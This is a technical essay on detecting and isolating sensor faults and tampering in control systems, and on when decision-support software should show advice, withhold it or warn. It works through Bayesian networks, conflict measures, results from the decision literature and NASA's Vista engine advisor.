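Nielsen, Lajic and Jensen (2012), in *Towards fault-tolerant decision support systems for ship operator guidance*, used residuals to guard against sensor faults in a system that advises a ship's master on course and speed. The system needs the wave height, which it can estimate from the ship's motion, so a broken motion sensor leads to a wrong estimate.

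The method uses measurements of a ship's heave (movement up and down), pitch (tilt from bow to stern), sway (movement from side to side) and vertical acceleration. The software calculates the wave height that would produce each measurement. If all four sensors are sound, the four wave heights should roughly agree. The software compares them in pairs, which gives six residuals. A fault in the heave sensor disturbs the three residuals that involve heave and leaves the other three near zero. Each sensor affects a different set of three, so the software can identify the faulty sensor from which residuals are disturbed.

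Engineers distinguish *detecting* a fault (establishing that something is wrong) from *isolating* it (establishing what is wrong). Nielsen and colleagues point out that detection needs only a model of normal behaviour, since any departure from it can signal a fault. Isolating a fault or identifying its type also requires a fault model, which describes what each fault would look like. On the ship, the fault model includes which residuals each faulty sensor would disturb.

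They tested the method on half an hour of motion recorded aboard a 275-metre container ship. They created artificial faults by multiplying the readings of one sensor or another by five between 600 and 1,300 seconds into the recording. The method detected and isolated all four faults, and the alarms started and stopped almost as soon as the faults did.

The test shows that the method works on real motion data, but a fivefold error is easy to detect. Nielsen and colleagues report that the method also worked for smaller factors. They left slow drift, which they call difficult but highly relevant, to future work. Half an hour of data from one ship is also too little to establish how often the method would raise false alarms over months at sea.

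### A broken valve or a broken flow meter

A residual shows that a reading disagrees with a model but not which of them is wrong. Suppose a model predicts that a valve will let through 10 litres per second, and the flow meter reads 4. The residual is −6 whether the valve has jammed partly shut or the meter is reading low.

If valves jam twice as often as meters fail, and both faults are equally likely to produce this mismatch, then after the mismatch appears the valve is still twice as likely as the meter to be the cause. If these are the only possible causes, *f* for the meter is one-third. Measuring the same mismatch more precisely would not change that. The ship system has a similar limit, because a broken heave sensor and a wrong calculation of how the ship heaves in waves would produce the same pattern of residuals.

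This distinction matters for gating because the two faults call for different messages. If the valve has jammed, the meter's reading is correct, and a warning about the meter would send the operator to the wrong device.

A fault in one sensor can also make a healthy one look faulty. *Any Time Probabilistic Reasoning for Sensor Validation* (2013) describes gas-turbine software that predicts each sensor's value from related sensors and flags the sensor if its actual reading is too improbable. When one sensor fails, the predictions for related healthy sensors are wrong, so the software flags them too. *A Probabilistic Model For Sensor Validation* (2013) uses the set of flagged sensors to trace the real fault. This method cannot distinguish one fault from two if the first already causes every flag that the second would cause.

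An additional sensor can help distinguish a faulty sensor from a fault elsewhere in the system. If a second meter on the same pipe shows 10 litres per second, the first meter is probably broken. If it also shows 4, the valve is more likely to be at fault. With enough spare sensors, a system can keep working without the faulty one. *Fault-Tolerant Spacecraft Attitude Determination using State Estimation Techniques* (2025) tests each sensor's residual separately, drops any sensor that fails the test, and estimates the spacecraft's orientation from the rest.

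Redundant sensors help much less if they can fail together. Suppose each of two flow meters has a 1% chance of being faulty. If they fail independently, both are faulty one time in 10,000. If there is also a one-in-1,000 chance that dirt has clogged both, double failures are about eleven times as common. Two clogged meters may also give matching wrong readings, which would make a working valve look jammed. A different kind of measurement, such as the level in the tank that feeds the pipe, is less likely to fail for the same reason.

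### Representing the sensor's status

A *Bayesian network* is a graph of uncertain variables and their dependencies. Software uses it to update probabilities from evidence. A simple network for the example tank has variables for the pump, the true pressure, the sensor's status and the reading. The pressure depends on the pump, and the reading depends on the pressure and the sensor's status. If the reading is low, software can use the network to compare the probabilities of a real drop in pressure and a faulty sensor.

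Suppose a healthy sensor shows a low value only when the pressure is low, and a faulty one shows a low value half the time regardless. While the invented tank's pump is drawing liquid out, the pressure is low 30% of the time, and a low reading raises *f* only from 0.01 to 0.017. With every pump off and the weather steady, the pressure is low just 0.5% of the time, and the same reading gives:

*f* = (0.01 × 0.5) ÷ (0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.005) = 0.503

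The gate should show the advice in the first case and warn in the second, although the sensor displays the same number.

The network also has to account for how long faults last. *Dynamic Bayesian Networks* (Lascarides, 2020), a set of lecture slides, describes a robot whose battery meter reads 5, or full, twenty times in a row and then reads 0. If the network does not properly account for sensor failure, it assigns a high probability to an empty battery. The simplest remedy is to include a 3% chance that the meter reads 0 when the battery is full. A sudden zero is then more likely to be a glitch, because the chance that a full battery empties in one step is far below 3%.

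This model of transient faults fails if the meter breaks permanently. After several consecutive zeros, the network again assigns a high probability to the battery being empty, since a long run of separate glitches is improbable. Lascarides therefore adds a variable for whether the meter is broken. A working meter has a 0.1% chance of breaking at each step, and a broken one stays broken and always reads 0. After a brief glitch, the probability that the meter is broken rises quickly, then drops back when the meter reads 5. If the zeros continue, that probability stays high, and the network estimates the charge from the battery's normal rate of discharge.

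Nicholson and Brady (2013), in *Sensor Validation using Dynamic Belief Networks*, applied the same idea to light beams that track a robot moving around a laboratory. Their original network treated contradictory signals as impossible. Adding a status variable for each beam let it attribute a contradiction to a defective sensor. In one example, the robot was at one end of a row of four regions when the beam at the far end signalled a crossing, so the sensor there had to be defective.

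The network also updated the probability that a sensor had been defective earlier. Each sensor had a 1% chance of being defective at the start and a 1% chance of failing at the next step. Once the far sensor was certainly defective, the probability that it had been defective from the start was 0.5025, since an initial defect and a later failure were almost equally likely. A gate could use this kind of calculation to decide whether to withdraw advice already shown.

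Intermittent faults are harder to represent. One option is to let a defective sensor return to working order, but the network then stops treating the sensor as faulty as soon as its readings look normal. Nicholson and Brady instead keep the sensor defective but allow it to give some correct readings. Their model would suit the gauge at Buncefield, which had been sticking on and off for months. Under the first model, each spell of normal readings would have restored confidence in the gauge.

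All these networks need a description of each fault. *Bayesian Diagnosability and Active Fault Identification* (2025) updates the probabilities of a list of possible faults as measurements arrive, and notes that the list might not include the actual fault. The probabilities on the list still add up to 1, so an unlisted fault can make a listed one look almost certain.

### Finding conflicts without examples of faults

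Software can also look for combinations of readings that don't fit together. Jensen, Chamberlain and colleagues (1990), in *Analysis in HUGIN of Data Conflict*, proposed a *conflict measure* that compares how often findings would coincide if they were unrelated with how often they coincide according to a model:

conflict = log₂ [(product of the findings' separate probabilities) ÷ (probability of all the findings together)]

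In normal operation, findings that belong together should coincide more often than they would by chance, which makes the measure negative. A positive value indicates a possible conflict.

Suppose the invented tank's sensor reads low 10% of the time and its relief vent is open 8% of the time. If the two were unrelated, they would coincide 0.8% of the time. But the vent opens when the pressure is high, so in normal operation they coincide only 0.05% of the time. The conflict is log₂(0.008 ÷ 0.0005) = log₂ 16 = 4. A low reading and a running pump coincide more often than they would if unrelated. If the pump runs 40% of the time and coincides with a low reading 8% of the time, the conflict is log₂(0.04 ÷ 0.08) = −1.

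Jensen and colleagues tried the measure on MUNIN, a medical system for diagnosing nerve and muscle disorders. They entered a full set of findings for one muscle, which the model's builder had supplied as normal, and the conflict was 23.3. They traced the conflict to one part of the network, and the builder realised he had given 200 microvolts for a measurement that should have been 540. With the correct value, the conflict fell to −1.5.

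A high conflict can also come from a rare but genuine event. Jensen and colleagues therefore calculate the factor by which the findings raise the probability of a possible explanation. The explanation accounts for the conflict if the base-2 logarithm of that factor exceeds the conflict. If the findings at the invented tank raised the probability of a sensor fault from 0.01 to 0.5, the logarithm would be log₂ 50 ≈ 5.6. This exceeds the conflict of 4, so a sensor fault would account for it. The test works only for explanations in the model. According to *On the Detection of Conflicts in Diagnostic Bayesian Networks Using Abstraction* (2013), it is very difficult to tell from a low probability alone whether a case is rare or lies outside what the model covers.

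The measure is attractive mainly because it needs no examples of faults. Nielsen and Jensen (2005), in *Alert Systems for production Plants*, applied it to a coal-fired power plant. (This is not the Nielsen of the ship study.) Faults at the plant were too rare to provide statistics, and the engineers could not say how each fault would appear in the readings. Nielsen and Jensen therefore built a network from 9,600 snapshots of normal operation, each containing 87 values. They then analysed recordings of two real faults before discussing their findings with the engineers.

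In the first recording, a pipe that fed coal into the plant clogged. The conflict turned positive at observation 1,136, within the range of 1,100 to 1,144 where the engineers had placed the start of the problem. In the second, a temperature sensor was faulty, and the conflict was high from the first observation. The engineers confirmed that the fault had begun before the recording.

The method was less successful at finding the source of each fault. For the clogged pipe, it singled out the sensor that measured water in the coal, since no sensor measured the blockage. A gate that relied on this result might have warned the operator about a healthy sensor. For the faulty temperature sensor, the method picked out six signals, and the engineers considered four of them relevant. The other two were target values set for the plant, not sensor readings.

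A conflict score of zero doesn't reliably separate faults from normal operation either. In simulated data from an oil facility with 140 sensors, strong agreement among most of the readings outweighed the disagreements, so the score generally stayed negative during faults. Large faults still produced visible jumps, but small ones were much harder to see. A decision-support system for chemical plants has also used conflict analysis. To turn a conflict score into *f*, engineers would need to know how often that score occurs with and without a sensor fault. That requires examples of faults, which the power plant lacked.

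### Deliberate tampering

In *Active Bayesian Inference for Robust Control under Sensor False Data Injection Attacks*, Andersson and Dán (2026) estimated, for each of three sensors, the probability that an attacker had altered it. They tested this in a simulation of a cart that moves back and forth to keep a pole upright. A wheel encoder, a camera and a motion sensor together measured the cart's position and speed and the pole's angle and rate of rotation.

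A detector raised an alert when one of these four quantities differed from its expected value. Because some quantities depended on more than one sensor, an alert did not by itself show which sensor was wrong. A Bayesian network combined the alerts to update the probability that each sensor was compromised, and the system stopped using sensors it considered compromised.

One version of the system could also test a suspect sensor by pushing the cart so that the predictions with and without that sensor would differ as much as possible, then comparing both with the next measurement. In the hypothetical tank, a similar test might be to add a tiny puff of nitrogen, to which a stuck sensor would not respond. This would be acceptable only if the puff were harmless even at high pressure.

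Probing is a way to check before acting, but it disturbs the system. In a simplified model, Andersson and Dán proved that an observation with higher accuracy and higher cost reduces the immediate expected cost either never or over a single range of probabilities. This matches the invented tank example, where a check was worthwhile over certain ranges. In Andersson and Dán's simulation, the best range for probing was narrow, from 0.5 to 0.59.

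Each attack scenario was run 50 times, and a run counted as a failure if the pole fell. The attacks added fixed errors to the wheel encoder alone, to the encoder and the motion sensor at overlapping times, or to all three sensors in turn. The new system was compared with five other methods: one had no defence, three gave less weight to suspicious measurements, and one ignored all sensors during an attack and relied on predictions. In the longer attacks, all five failed every time. Both versions of the new system failed much less often, and the version with probing did better, especially when the attack involved several sensors. No method failed when there was no attack.

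The advantage of probing was clearest after an attack on the encoder ended while the attack on the motion sensor continued. Probing let the system determine sooner that the encoder was no longer under attack, whereas without it the system kept assigning a high probability to an encoder attack.

These results are encouraging, but the attacks were simple, simulated, and lasted at most a few seconds. The calculation also assumes that attacks on different sensors are independent, which would be wrong if an attacker made two sensors agree. *Dual Detection Framework for Faults and Integrity Attacks in Cyber-Physical Control Systems* (2025) notes that some stealthy attacks are hard to detect using only the data available to the controller.

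### Telling an attack from a fault

Knowing that a reading is false is enough to withhold the advice, but the repair depends on the cause, since replacing a sensor doesn't keep an attacker out. Chockalingam (2020), in *Distinguishing Attacks and Failures in Industrial Control Systems*, built a Bayesian network to tell attacks from failures at Dutch floodgates, where a false water level could cause a gate to open or close at the wrong time. The network assumes the sensor is wrong, so it estimates the cause rather than *f*.

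Because no usable records of past attacks existed, Chockalingam obtained the network's probabilities from ten experts. Eight factors affected whether an attack or a technical failure was more likely. A full table would have needed 256 probabilities, but a simplifying assumption about how the factors combine meant that the experts had to answer only nine questions. In one invented scenario, the sensor was poorly maintained and worked again after cleaning, and the network gave a technical failure the higher probability. In another, strangers could easily reach the sensor and a redundant sensor was also wrong, and it gave an attack the higher probability. Chockalingam could not test the network on a real floodgate, so its accuracy is unknown.

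Such a network depends heavily on its setting, including in how it interprets a redundant sensor. When two water-level sensors at a floodgate are wrong, the cause may be an attack, while two wrong rain gauges may be the result of a dust storm. *Analysis, detection and control of secure and safe cyber-physical control systems* (2026) points out that faults and attacks can also occur together and hide each other's effects.

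Software records can supply evidence that the physical measurements lack. *Differentiation Between Faults and Cyberattacks through Combined Analysis of Cyberspace Logs* (Ahsan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for systems that manage solar panels, batteries and other small power sources. The method traces how a suspicious measurement passed through the control software and compares the path with logged events. The researchers demonstrated it on five case studies, including one designed to show when it could reach the wrong conclusion. The method is only partly automatic, so it is better suited to investigating an incident afterward than to a gate that must act within seconds.

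### Whether the probabilities can be trusted

A gate compares the fault probability *f* with a threshold, so *f* has to be *calibrated*. This means that when the system gives a value of about 0.15, the sensor is faulty about 15% of the time. Calibration differs from accuracy. *Filtering Framework for Aircraft Localization During Taxiing Using Semantic Segmentation* (2026), which concerns estimates of an aircraft's position on the ground, explains that an estimator can have small errors on average and still be overconfident.

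The ship, power-plant and cart studies counted alarms or failures, but none tested whether their fault probabilities or scores were calibrated. Recent work on the models used to compute residuals suggests that calibration needs testing. Yan, Zhan and colleagues (2025) show in *Credible Uncertainty Quantification under Noise and System Model Mismatch* that an estimator's own measure of its uncertainty can mislead when its assumptions about noise or the system are wrong. Their method for distinguishing these two errors was right in 80 to 100% of simulated cases, and they also applied it to real positioning data.

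Such errors can change *f* greatly. In the invented tank example, a residual of 12 millibars gave *f* = 0.81, assuming healthy residuals have a standard deviation of 3 millibars. If the true standard deviation is 4.5 millibars, *f* is 0.07, and the gate should show the advice it was about to withhold. An error in the prior also affects every later value of *f*.

Engineers can measure how often a check misses faults by introducing artificial faults, as the ship study did, and how often it raises false alarms by running it on healthy sensors. Neither test measures how common real faults are. To estimate that, engineers have to record what technicians find when they inspect sensors, including some that the software classified as healthy.

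Checking calibration takes a lot of data. Suppose engineers at many plants like the invented one inspect a total of 100 sensors, each with a calculated *f* of 0.15. Even if the calculation is calibrated, they could easily find from 8 to 22 faults. A hundred inspections are therefore too few to establish whether the true probability is above or below the threshold of 0.143.

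## Why withhold advice that an operator is free to ignore?

An operator who receives advice can still do anything they could have done without it. They can follow the advice if it looks right and ignore it if it doesn't, so withholding it seems to remove something useful without protecting them from anything.

This objection has a theorem behind it. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that someone who maximises expected utility can never expect to lose by looking at free evidence before choosing. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, sets out the proof and traces the idea back to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson. It rests on one inequality:

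average, over the possible results, of the best expected utility after each result ≥ best expected utility without looking

The left side cannot be smaller, because a person who has seen the evidence could still take the action they would have taken without it. It is larger unless a single action is best whatever the evidence shows.

Neth's *Rational Aversion to Information* illustrates the theorem with a race between two horses that seem equally likely to win. A correct bet wins $1 and a wrong one loses $2, so the best choice is not to bet. But one horse has a three-in-four chance of winning in rain, and the other has the same chance in sunshine. After an accurate weather forecast, a bet on the favoured horse is worth 0.75 × $1 − 0.25 × $2 = $0.25 on average. Anyone who can hear the forecast for free should therefore do so before deciding whether to bet.

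The objection also applies to the software that chooses the advice. Suppose this software already accounts for sensor faults and, at the invented tank, can recommend either "add nitrogen" or "read the mechanical gauge first". With the utilities in the original table, it would switch between the two at a fault probability of 0.143. This is also the gate's threshold, so a separate gate would be redundant.

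The simplest justification for withholding advice applies when the software treats every sensor reading as true. The gate then accounts for the probability of a fault, which the advice leaves out. Engineers could instead rebuild the software to include that probability, but a separate gate is easier to test. The other possible justifications are that the operator may trust the advice too much or lose time considering it.

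### Deciding what someone else should know

Good's theorem can still hold when a sensor is doubtful. In *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, Graves extended it to people who learn from uncertain evidence, provided they revise their probabilities using a rule from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey. An ideal operator would give a doubtful reading less weight.

Neth points out that Good's proof requires people to be certain that they will revise their probabilities correctly in response to evidence. Someone who thinks they might get this wrong may be rationally required to refuse free information, even if they would have got it right.

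Neth also notes that the argument fails when one person decides whether another should learn something, a limit Good himself described in 1974. This limit matters more for a gate, which always decides whether someone else receives information. The gate calculates expected utility using its own fault probability, while the operator acts on theirs. Suppose the invented tank's sensor has a 30% chance of being faulty but the operator takes its reading at face value. The operator would welcome the advice to add nitrogen, even though the advice has an expected utility of 10 units and silence has 40.

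The obvious remedy is to correct the operator's probability, and a warning does this. Good's theorem is therefore a much better argument against silence than against warnings. Taken strictly, it even favours showing the advice and the warning together, since an ideal operator would use both. Only experiments can establish whether real operators do.

Even an operator who judges the evidence correctly may not feel free to act on it. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, model a decision-maker who suffers a personal loss after going against a recommendation and turning out to be wrong. A judge who releases a defendant against the software's advice, for example, may face an audit or a public backlash if the defendant reoffends. Even without an audit, people who dislike losses more than they like gains could behave the same way if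 they judge losses relative to the recommended action.

At the invented tank, the threshold of 0.143 comes from a loss of 40 units for a needless check and 240 for bad advice. Suppose managers reprimand operators who delay acting on the software's advice when the sensor was working, and an operator dreads the reprimand as much as the delay. Their loss from a needless check is then 80 units, and the formula used by McLaughlin and Spiess gives a personal threshold of 80 ÷ (80 + 240) = 0.25. An operator who puts the chance of a fault at 0.2 will add nitrogen, although checking first would lower the expected loss by 16 units on the original figures.

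If the software makes no recommendation, the operator has nothing to overrule and goes back to a threshold of 0.143. McLaughlin and Spiess therefore suggest withholding recommendations when the algorithm is least certain. Their argument is theoretical. A plant could presumably get much of the same benefit by not punishing operators who overrule the software.

### The cost of considering advice

Advice takes time to consider even if the operator rejects it. Lehner, Mullin and Cohen (1989), in *When Should a Decision Maker Ignore the Advice of a Decision Aid?*, imagine a person who is right 60% of the time alone and an aid that is right 70% of the time. The person knows that the aid makes mistakes, so they think about each recommendation and accept half of them, with no ability to tell good advice from bad. After rejecting advice they have less time left to solve the problem, and are right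 only 40% of the time. Together they are right this often:

0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.55

The pair does worse than either would alone. Accuracy rises linearly with the share of advice accepted, so a person who accepts advice at random has to accept two-thirds of it to get back to 60%. The person does best by accepting all of it, which makes the person redundant.

Lehner and colleagues anticipate the objection that people accept good advice more often than bad. They consider this unlikely without specific evidence, because a less accurate operator would have to spot the errors of more accurate software before even working on the problem. Their argument seems too strong for sensor faults, because an operator who is worse than the software at choosing actions may still know that a technician was working on the sensor that morning.

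The aid's reasoning might help a person who has rejected its conclusion, but software can show a partial analysis without recommending anything.

The results are much better if the person can discriminate. In these examples, the person is again right 60% of the time alone:

| Accuracy of the aid | How the person uses it | Accuracy of the pair |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | Accepts half of the advice at random | 55% |
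| 70% | Accepts 70% of good advice and 30% of bad | 66% |
| 55% | Accepts 90% of good advice and 10% of bad | 68% |
| 70% | Predicts, correctly 70% of the time, whether they would succeed alone, and uses the aid only if not | 74% |

In the third example, the aid is less accurate than the person, yet the pair outperforms both. In the second, the pair does worse than the aid alone. Under the same assumptions, the person would need to accept about 78% of the good advice and reject about 78% of the bad for the pair to match the aid's 70%. A person who is moderately good at telling good advice from bad can therefore do better with the aid than without it, but still do worse than the aid alone.

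Lehner and colleagues suggest, among other remedies, building "metarules" into the aid that identify when people should ignore its advice, for example because much of the data is missing. A gate for sensor faults is one such metarule.

They also argue that an aid is less useful if it succeeds on the same problems as its user, but they use the wrong baseline. They suppose that the aid solves every problem the person could solve alone, and that the person accepts 70% of good advice and 30% of bad. They calculate that the pair is then right 67% of the time, and compare this with 68%, which comes from the example with the less accurate aid. The correct baseline is 65.8%, which would mean that the overlap helps slightly.

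The 67% is also wrong, because it allows the person their full accuracy of 60% after rejecting advice. With the reduced accuracy of 40% used in the rest of the example, the pair is right 61% of the time:

0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.7 × (0.4 ÷ 0.7) = 0.61

This is below 65.8%, so their conclusion holds after all. It applies to a control room, where an operator who rejects the software's advice and then consults the same stuck sensor will tend to fail when the software fails. Reading a separate mechanical gauge gives the operator a better chance of being right when the software is wrong.

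### How acceptance changes the threshold

The original table for the invented tank assumed that the operator always follows advice. Suppose instead that an operator who rejects it ends up where silence would have left them, with 70 units if the sensor is healthy and −30 if it is faulty. Call advice good if the sensor is healthy and bad if it is faulty. If the operator rejects half of the bad advice, the utility of advising with a faulty sensor becomes:

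0.5 × (−200) + 0.5 × (−30) = −115

If they also accept all of the good advice, the expected utility of advising is 100 − 215*f*. A warning is still worth 60 − 20*f*, so the threshold rises to 40 ÷ 195, or about 0.205. Other patterns of rejection give different thresholds:

| Operator's behaviour | Expected utility of advising | Threshold for warning |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts all advice | 100 − 300*f* | 0.143 |
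| Rejects half of the bad advice only | 100 − 215*f* | 0.205 |
| Rejects all of the bad advice only | 100 − 130*f* | 0.364 |
| Rejects half of all advice | 85 − 200*f* | 0.139 |

An operator who rejects good and bad advice at the same rate hardly changes the threshold, because the benefit of good advice falls along with the harm of bad advice. The system does become less useful, however. At *f* = 0.1, advice is worth 70 units to an operator who accepts everything, 65 to one who rejects half at random, and 78.5 to one who rejects half of the bad advice and none of the good. Engineers therefore need separate acceptance rates for good and bad advice, since an overall rate could hide whether an operator can tell the two apart.

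The operator who rejects all bad advice is closest to the one in the original objection. For this operator, advice is no worse than silence at any fault probability, as Good's theorem would suggest. The gate should still replace the advice with a warning when the fault probability is above 0.364, because only the warning sends the operator to the mechanical gauge.

Silence can be the best option when rejecting advice takes time. Suppose the operator rejects half of all advice at random and each rejection wastes time worth 10 units. Advising is then worth 80 − 200*f*, and silence is best when *f* is between 0.1 and 0.125. If the operator instead rejects half of the good advice and none of the bad, perhaps because a steady false reading looks more trustworthy than a noisy true one, silence is best over a wider range, from 0.081 to 0.125, even if rejections waste no time.

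### Learning when to advise

Software can learn from experience which advice is worth showing. Noti and Chen trained a policy on 6,250 predictions by 250 people to decide when to show someone the software's estimate of a defendant's risk. The policy needed the person's own estimate first, so it would not work where people wait for advice before forming a view.

They then tested the policy on 1,096 online workers, who each assessed 50 defendants. On a scale where 1 is perfect, people scored 0.719 with no advice, 0.770 when they always saw the algorithm's estimate, and 0.781 with the learned policy. A policy that showed the estimate exactly when it was more accurate, which requires knowing the outcome in advance, raised the score to 0.825. The algorithm alone scored about 0.80, slightly better than people with the learned policy, but those people did slightly better than the algorithm on another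 measure that penalises large errors less heavily.

The improvement over constant advice is modest, but the learned policy achieved it while showing advice in only 37% of cases. When their own estimate differed from the algorithm's, people under this policy adopted the algorithm's exact estimate 74% of the time, compared with 31% for people who always saw advice. Better selection probably explains little of this gap, because people who received advice at random adopted it 68% of the time. Within that random group, those who happened to receive less advice tended to follow it more, which Noti and Chen call a scarcity effect. The participants were not judges, and their answers did not affect any real defendant.

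This policy considers whether the advice is better than the person's judgement, but not whether the person will accept it or how much effort a disagreement will take. Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang (2024), in *The Value of AI Advice*, include both. Their system also waits for the person to decide and then calculates the expected loss from giving advice that contradicts the decision:

expected loss = *p* × loss if the person follows the advice + (1 − *p*) × loss if they keep their own decision + *α*

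Here *p* is the probability that the person accepts the advice, estimated from their confidence and the software's, and *α* is the loss from reconciling the disagreement, such as a doctor's time. If the system withholds the advice, the only loss is from the person's own decision. The system advises only if doing so lowers the expected loss.

With two possible decisions and a loss of 1 for any error, the rule becomes simple. If the advice has a probability *q* of being right, accepting it corrects an error with probability *q* and causes one with probability 1 − *q*. The system should advise when:

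*p* × (2*q* − 1) > *α*

Suppose the advice is 80% likely to be right and a disagreement is a tenth as bad as an error. If the operator would accept the advice half the time, the left side is 0.3, and the system should give it. If the operator would accept it one time in ten, the left side is 0.06, and the system should withhold it.

A sensor fault affects this rule by changing *q*. Suppose the advice is right 99% of the time with a healthy sensor and 20% of the time with a faulty one. At *f* = 0.3, *q* is about 0.75. If *p* is 0.5 and *α* is 0.3, software that assumes the sensor is healthy calculates 0.49 and advises, while software that allows for the fault calculates 0.25 and doesn't.

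Wolczynski and colleagues tested their method on simulated people, using data about heart disease, loan applications and employees leaving their jobs. Some were right 95% of the time in general but 60% of the time for a particular group, such as heart patients under 50. Others were always right on cases that were hard for a simple AI model and right 60% of the time on the rest. Their confidence matched their accuracy imperfectly or not at all, and a formula from earlier research on real people determined how likely they were to accept advice.

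The main comparison was with a conventional adviser that was trained only for accuracy and advised on every case. In one heart-disease test, the simulated doctor was right 83% of the time and the conventional adviser's model was right 78% of the time. The adviser made the results worse even when disagreements carried no penalty. Conventional advisers could also do harm when they were more accurate than the person. In the main tests, the selective adviser either improved on the person's unaided results or did not make them worse.

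In another test, the penalty for missing a case of heart disease was three times that for a false diagnosis, and disagreements again carried no penalty. The selective adviser reduced the average loss per patient by 0.122 and the conventional one by only 0.002, although both contradicted the doctor in about 28% of cases. The selective adviser's advice reduced the average loss by 0.218 through patients who had the disease and increased it by 0.094 through those who didn't, compared with 0.081 and 0.079 for the conventional adviser. The selective adviser increased the doctor's total number of errors by about 18%, but nearly all the extra errors were false diagnoses, which carried the smaller penalty.

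These results show that the method works on people who behave as the simulation assumes, but real experts may behave differently. The method also needs records of each person's decisions, confidence and responses to advice. The benefits shrank when Wolczynski and colleagues made the estimates of *p* less accurate. A plant where sensors rarely fail would have few records of how its operators respond to advice based on a false reading.

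The method also favours advice that the operator will find convincing. This is sensible if the software's stated confidence is sound. If that confidence ignores sensor faults, the system could select the advice most likely to persuade the operator to act on a false reading.

### When advice discourages checking

So far the operator's other information has been fixed. In practice, people often see advice first and then decide how much more to find out. Chen, Lin and Huang (2026), in *Does AI Help or Harm?*, show that advice can lead to worse decisions by changing that choice, even if the advice is true and the person reasons perfectly. (This Chen is not Noti's co-author.)

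In one example, a doctor can investigate a patient before deciding whether to treat, and learning more takes more effort. The AI identifies severe cases without error but provides no other information.

| Patient's condition | Share of patients | Value of treatment | Treated without AI | Treated with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 30% | 1 | 44% | 0% |
| Treatment harmful | 60% | −3 | 1% | 0% |
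| Severe | 10% | 3 | 86% | 100% |

Without the AI, the doctor investigates and treats most of the severe cases and many of the low-risk ones. With it, the doctor treats every severe case immediately. Treatment would harm two in three of the remaining patients and help the others only mildly, so investigating them is no longer worth the effort and the doctor treats none of them. The average value of the decisions falls by 17.6%, from 0.364 to 0.300.

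The doctor is nevertheless better off. Without the AI, the effort of investigating subtracted 0.244 from the doctor's utility, leaving a net value of 0.120. With the AI, the doctor makes no effort and the net value is 0.300. This rise in the doctor's own utility is consistent with Good's theorem. The patients lose because they gain nothing from the effort the doctor saves. The same conflict of interest could arise in the invented tank example, where the operator has to walk to the gauge but the plant bears most of the damage from a rupture.

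In another example, which used a different formula for effort, Chen and colleagues found that advice reduced the value of the decisions by 22.5% and the net value by 21.1%. If the doctor had investigated exactly as before, the advice could not have made the decisions worse on average. The net value can therefore fall only because the same investigation now takes more effort. Under this formula, the effort required depends on what the doctor already believes, so advice that takes no effort to read can make it harder to find out anything else.

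Chen and colleagues also give a test for when such harm is possible. Advice moves a person from a starting belief to one of several possible beliefs, which average out to the original. The test uses a graph of the value of the final decision against the starting belief, allowing for whatever the person would then choose to investigate. If the graph is convex, meaning that it never rises above the straight line joining any two of its points, no advice can lower the average value of decisions. If the graph is not convex, some advice with only two possible messages will lower that average.

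With only two possible states, the graph is always convex. So if the operator of the invented tank were unsure only whether the sensor works, true advice could not make an ideal operator's decisions worse on average. But a low reading might mean that the pressure is low, the sensor is stuck, or a nozzle has broken and the nitrogen supply cannot keep up. With three or more states, advice that correctly rules out one danger can make checking for another seem not worthwhile.

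Advice can also divert attention without stopping an investigation. Chen and colleagues describe a system for sorting patients with three serious categories, each worth 30 points if correctly identified, and a routine one worth 5. Without advice, the person concentrates on telling the serious categories apart. Advice that a case is probably routine makes the routine category worth considering and draws effort away from the others. The value of the decisions falls by only about 0.6%, so the example shows that the effect exists but not that it is large.

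Improving the advice can make decisions worse at first. In a further example, the value of the decisions fell from 5.36 to 4.42 as the advice became more informative, then rose to 5.72 when it revealed everything. Partial information discouraged operators from investigating before it was good enough to replace their investigation. Making advice easier to interpret can have the same effect.

Chen and colleagues recommend that organisations record follow-up tests and checks as well as final decisions. In the hypothetical tank example, engineers could count how often operators still read the mechanical gauge after the software advises adding nitrogen. If operators check less often than the engineers assumed when estimating the loss from bad advice, the true loss is larger and the threshold for warning should be lower.

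## How have control-room systems handled doubtful inputs?

Two systems built for control rooms used expected utility to choose advice and looked for faults. NASA's Vista advised the flight controllers who monitored the Space Shuttle's engines from 1993, and a European research system advised volunteers at a simulated formaldehyde plant. Vista included sensor faults among the possible explanations of its readings, so doubt about a sensor could change its advice. The formaldehyde system looked for faults in valves and automatic controls, but its designers describe no way for it to check for sensor faults. Neither system calculated whether to show its advice, withhold it or give a warning.

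### Sensor faults in Vista's engine model

The Shuttle fired two large manoeuvring engines to enter orbit, adjust its orbit and return to Earth. Helium kept each engine's fuel and oxidiser tanks under pressure. Flight controllers in Houston watched the pressures and temperatures and had to decide quickly what to do if a reading looked wrong during a burn (an engine firing). Continuing with a damaged engine could destroy the Shuttle, but stopping too early could force the crew to ditch in the ocean or miss a chance to return to Earth.

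In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach to the Display of Information for Time-Critical Decisions*, Horvitz, Ruokangas and colleagues describe Vista's first prototype, which diagnosed faults with a Bayesian network. Two separate sensors measured the helium pressure, and the network included a possible error in each, so it could compare the probability of a sensor fault with that of a real loss of helium.

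The network also represented how different sensors fail (Horvitz and Barry, *Display of Information for Time-Critical Decision Making*, 2013; first published in 1995). Experienced controllers suspected a sensor if, for example, its reading oscillated in a smooth wave or rose when the quantity it measured could only fall.

Barry, Horvitz and colleagues explain in *Vista Goes Online* that controllers often had to diagnose an engine after an earlier failure had disabled many of its main sensors. The network then relied on secondary sensors and on how common each fault was. But the program first converted each reading it did receive to a category such as low, normal or high, so a reading just below the limit counted as much as one far below it.

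### Ranking actions during a burn

The operational version, Vista-II, went into service in 1993. It calculated the probability of each fault and then scored four actions: continue the burn, stop it, or switch to one of two backup configurations. The score was the expected utility of the action:

expected utility of action = sum over all faults of P(fault | readings) × utility of action given that fault

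A made-up example shows how a doubtful sensor affected the ranking. Suppose a low reading has a 0.7 probability of coming from a faulty sensor and 0.3 of coming from a failed engine. Continuing has a utility of 100 if only the sensor is faulty and −400 if the engine has failed. Stopping has a utility of −20 if only the sensor is faulty and 60 if the engine has failed.

Continue: 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × (−400) = −50

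Stop: 0.7 × (−20) + 0.3 × 60 = 4

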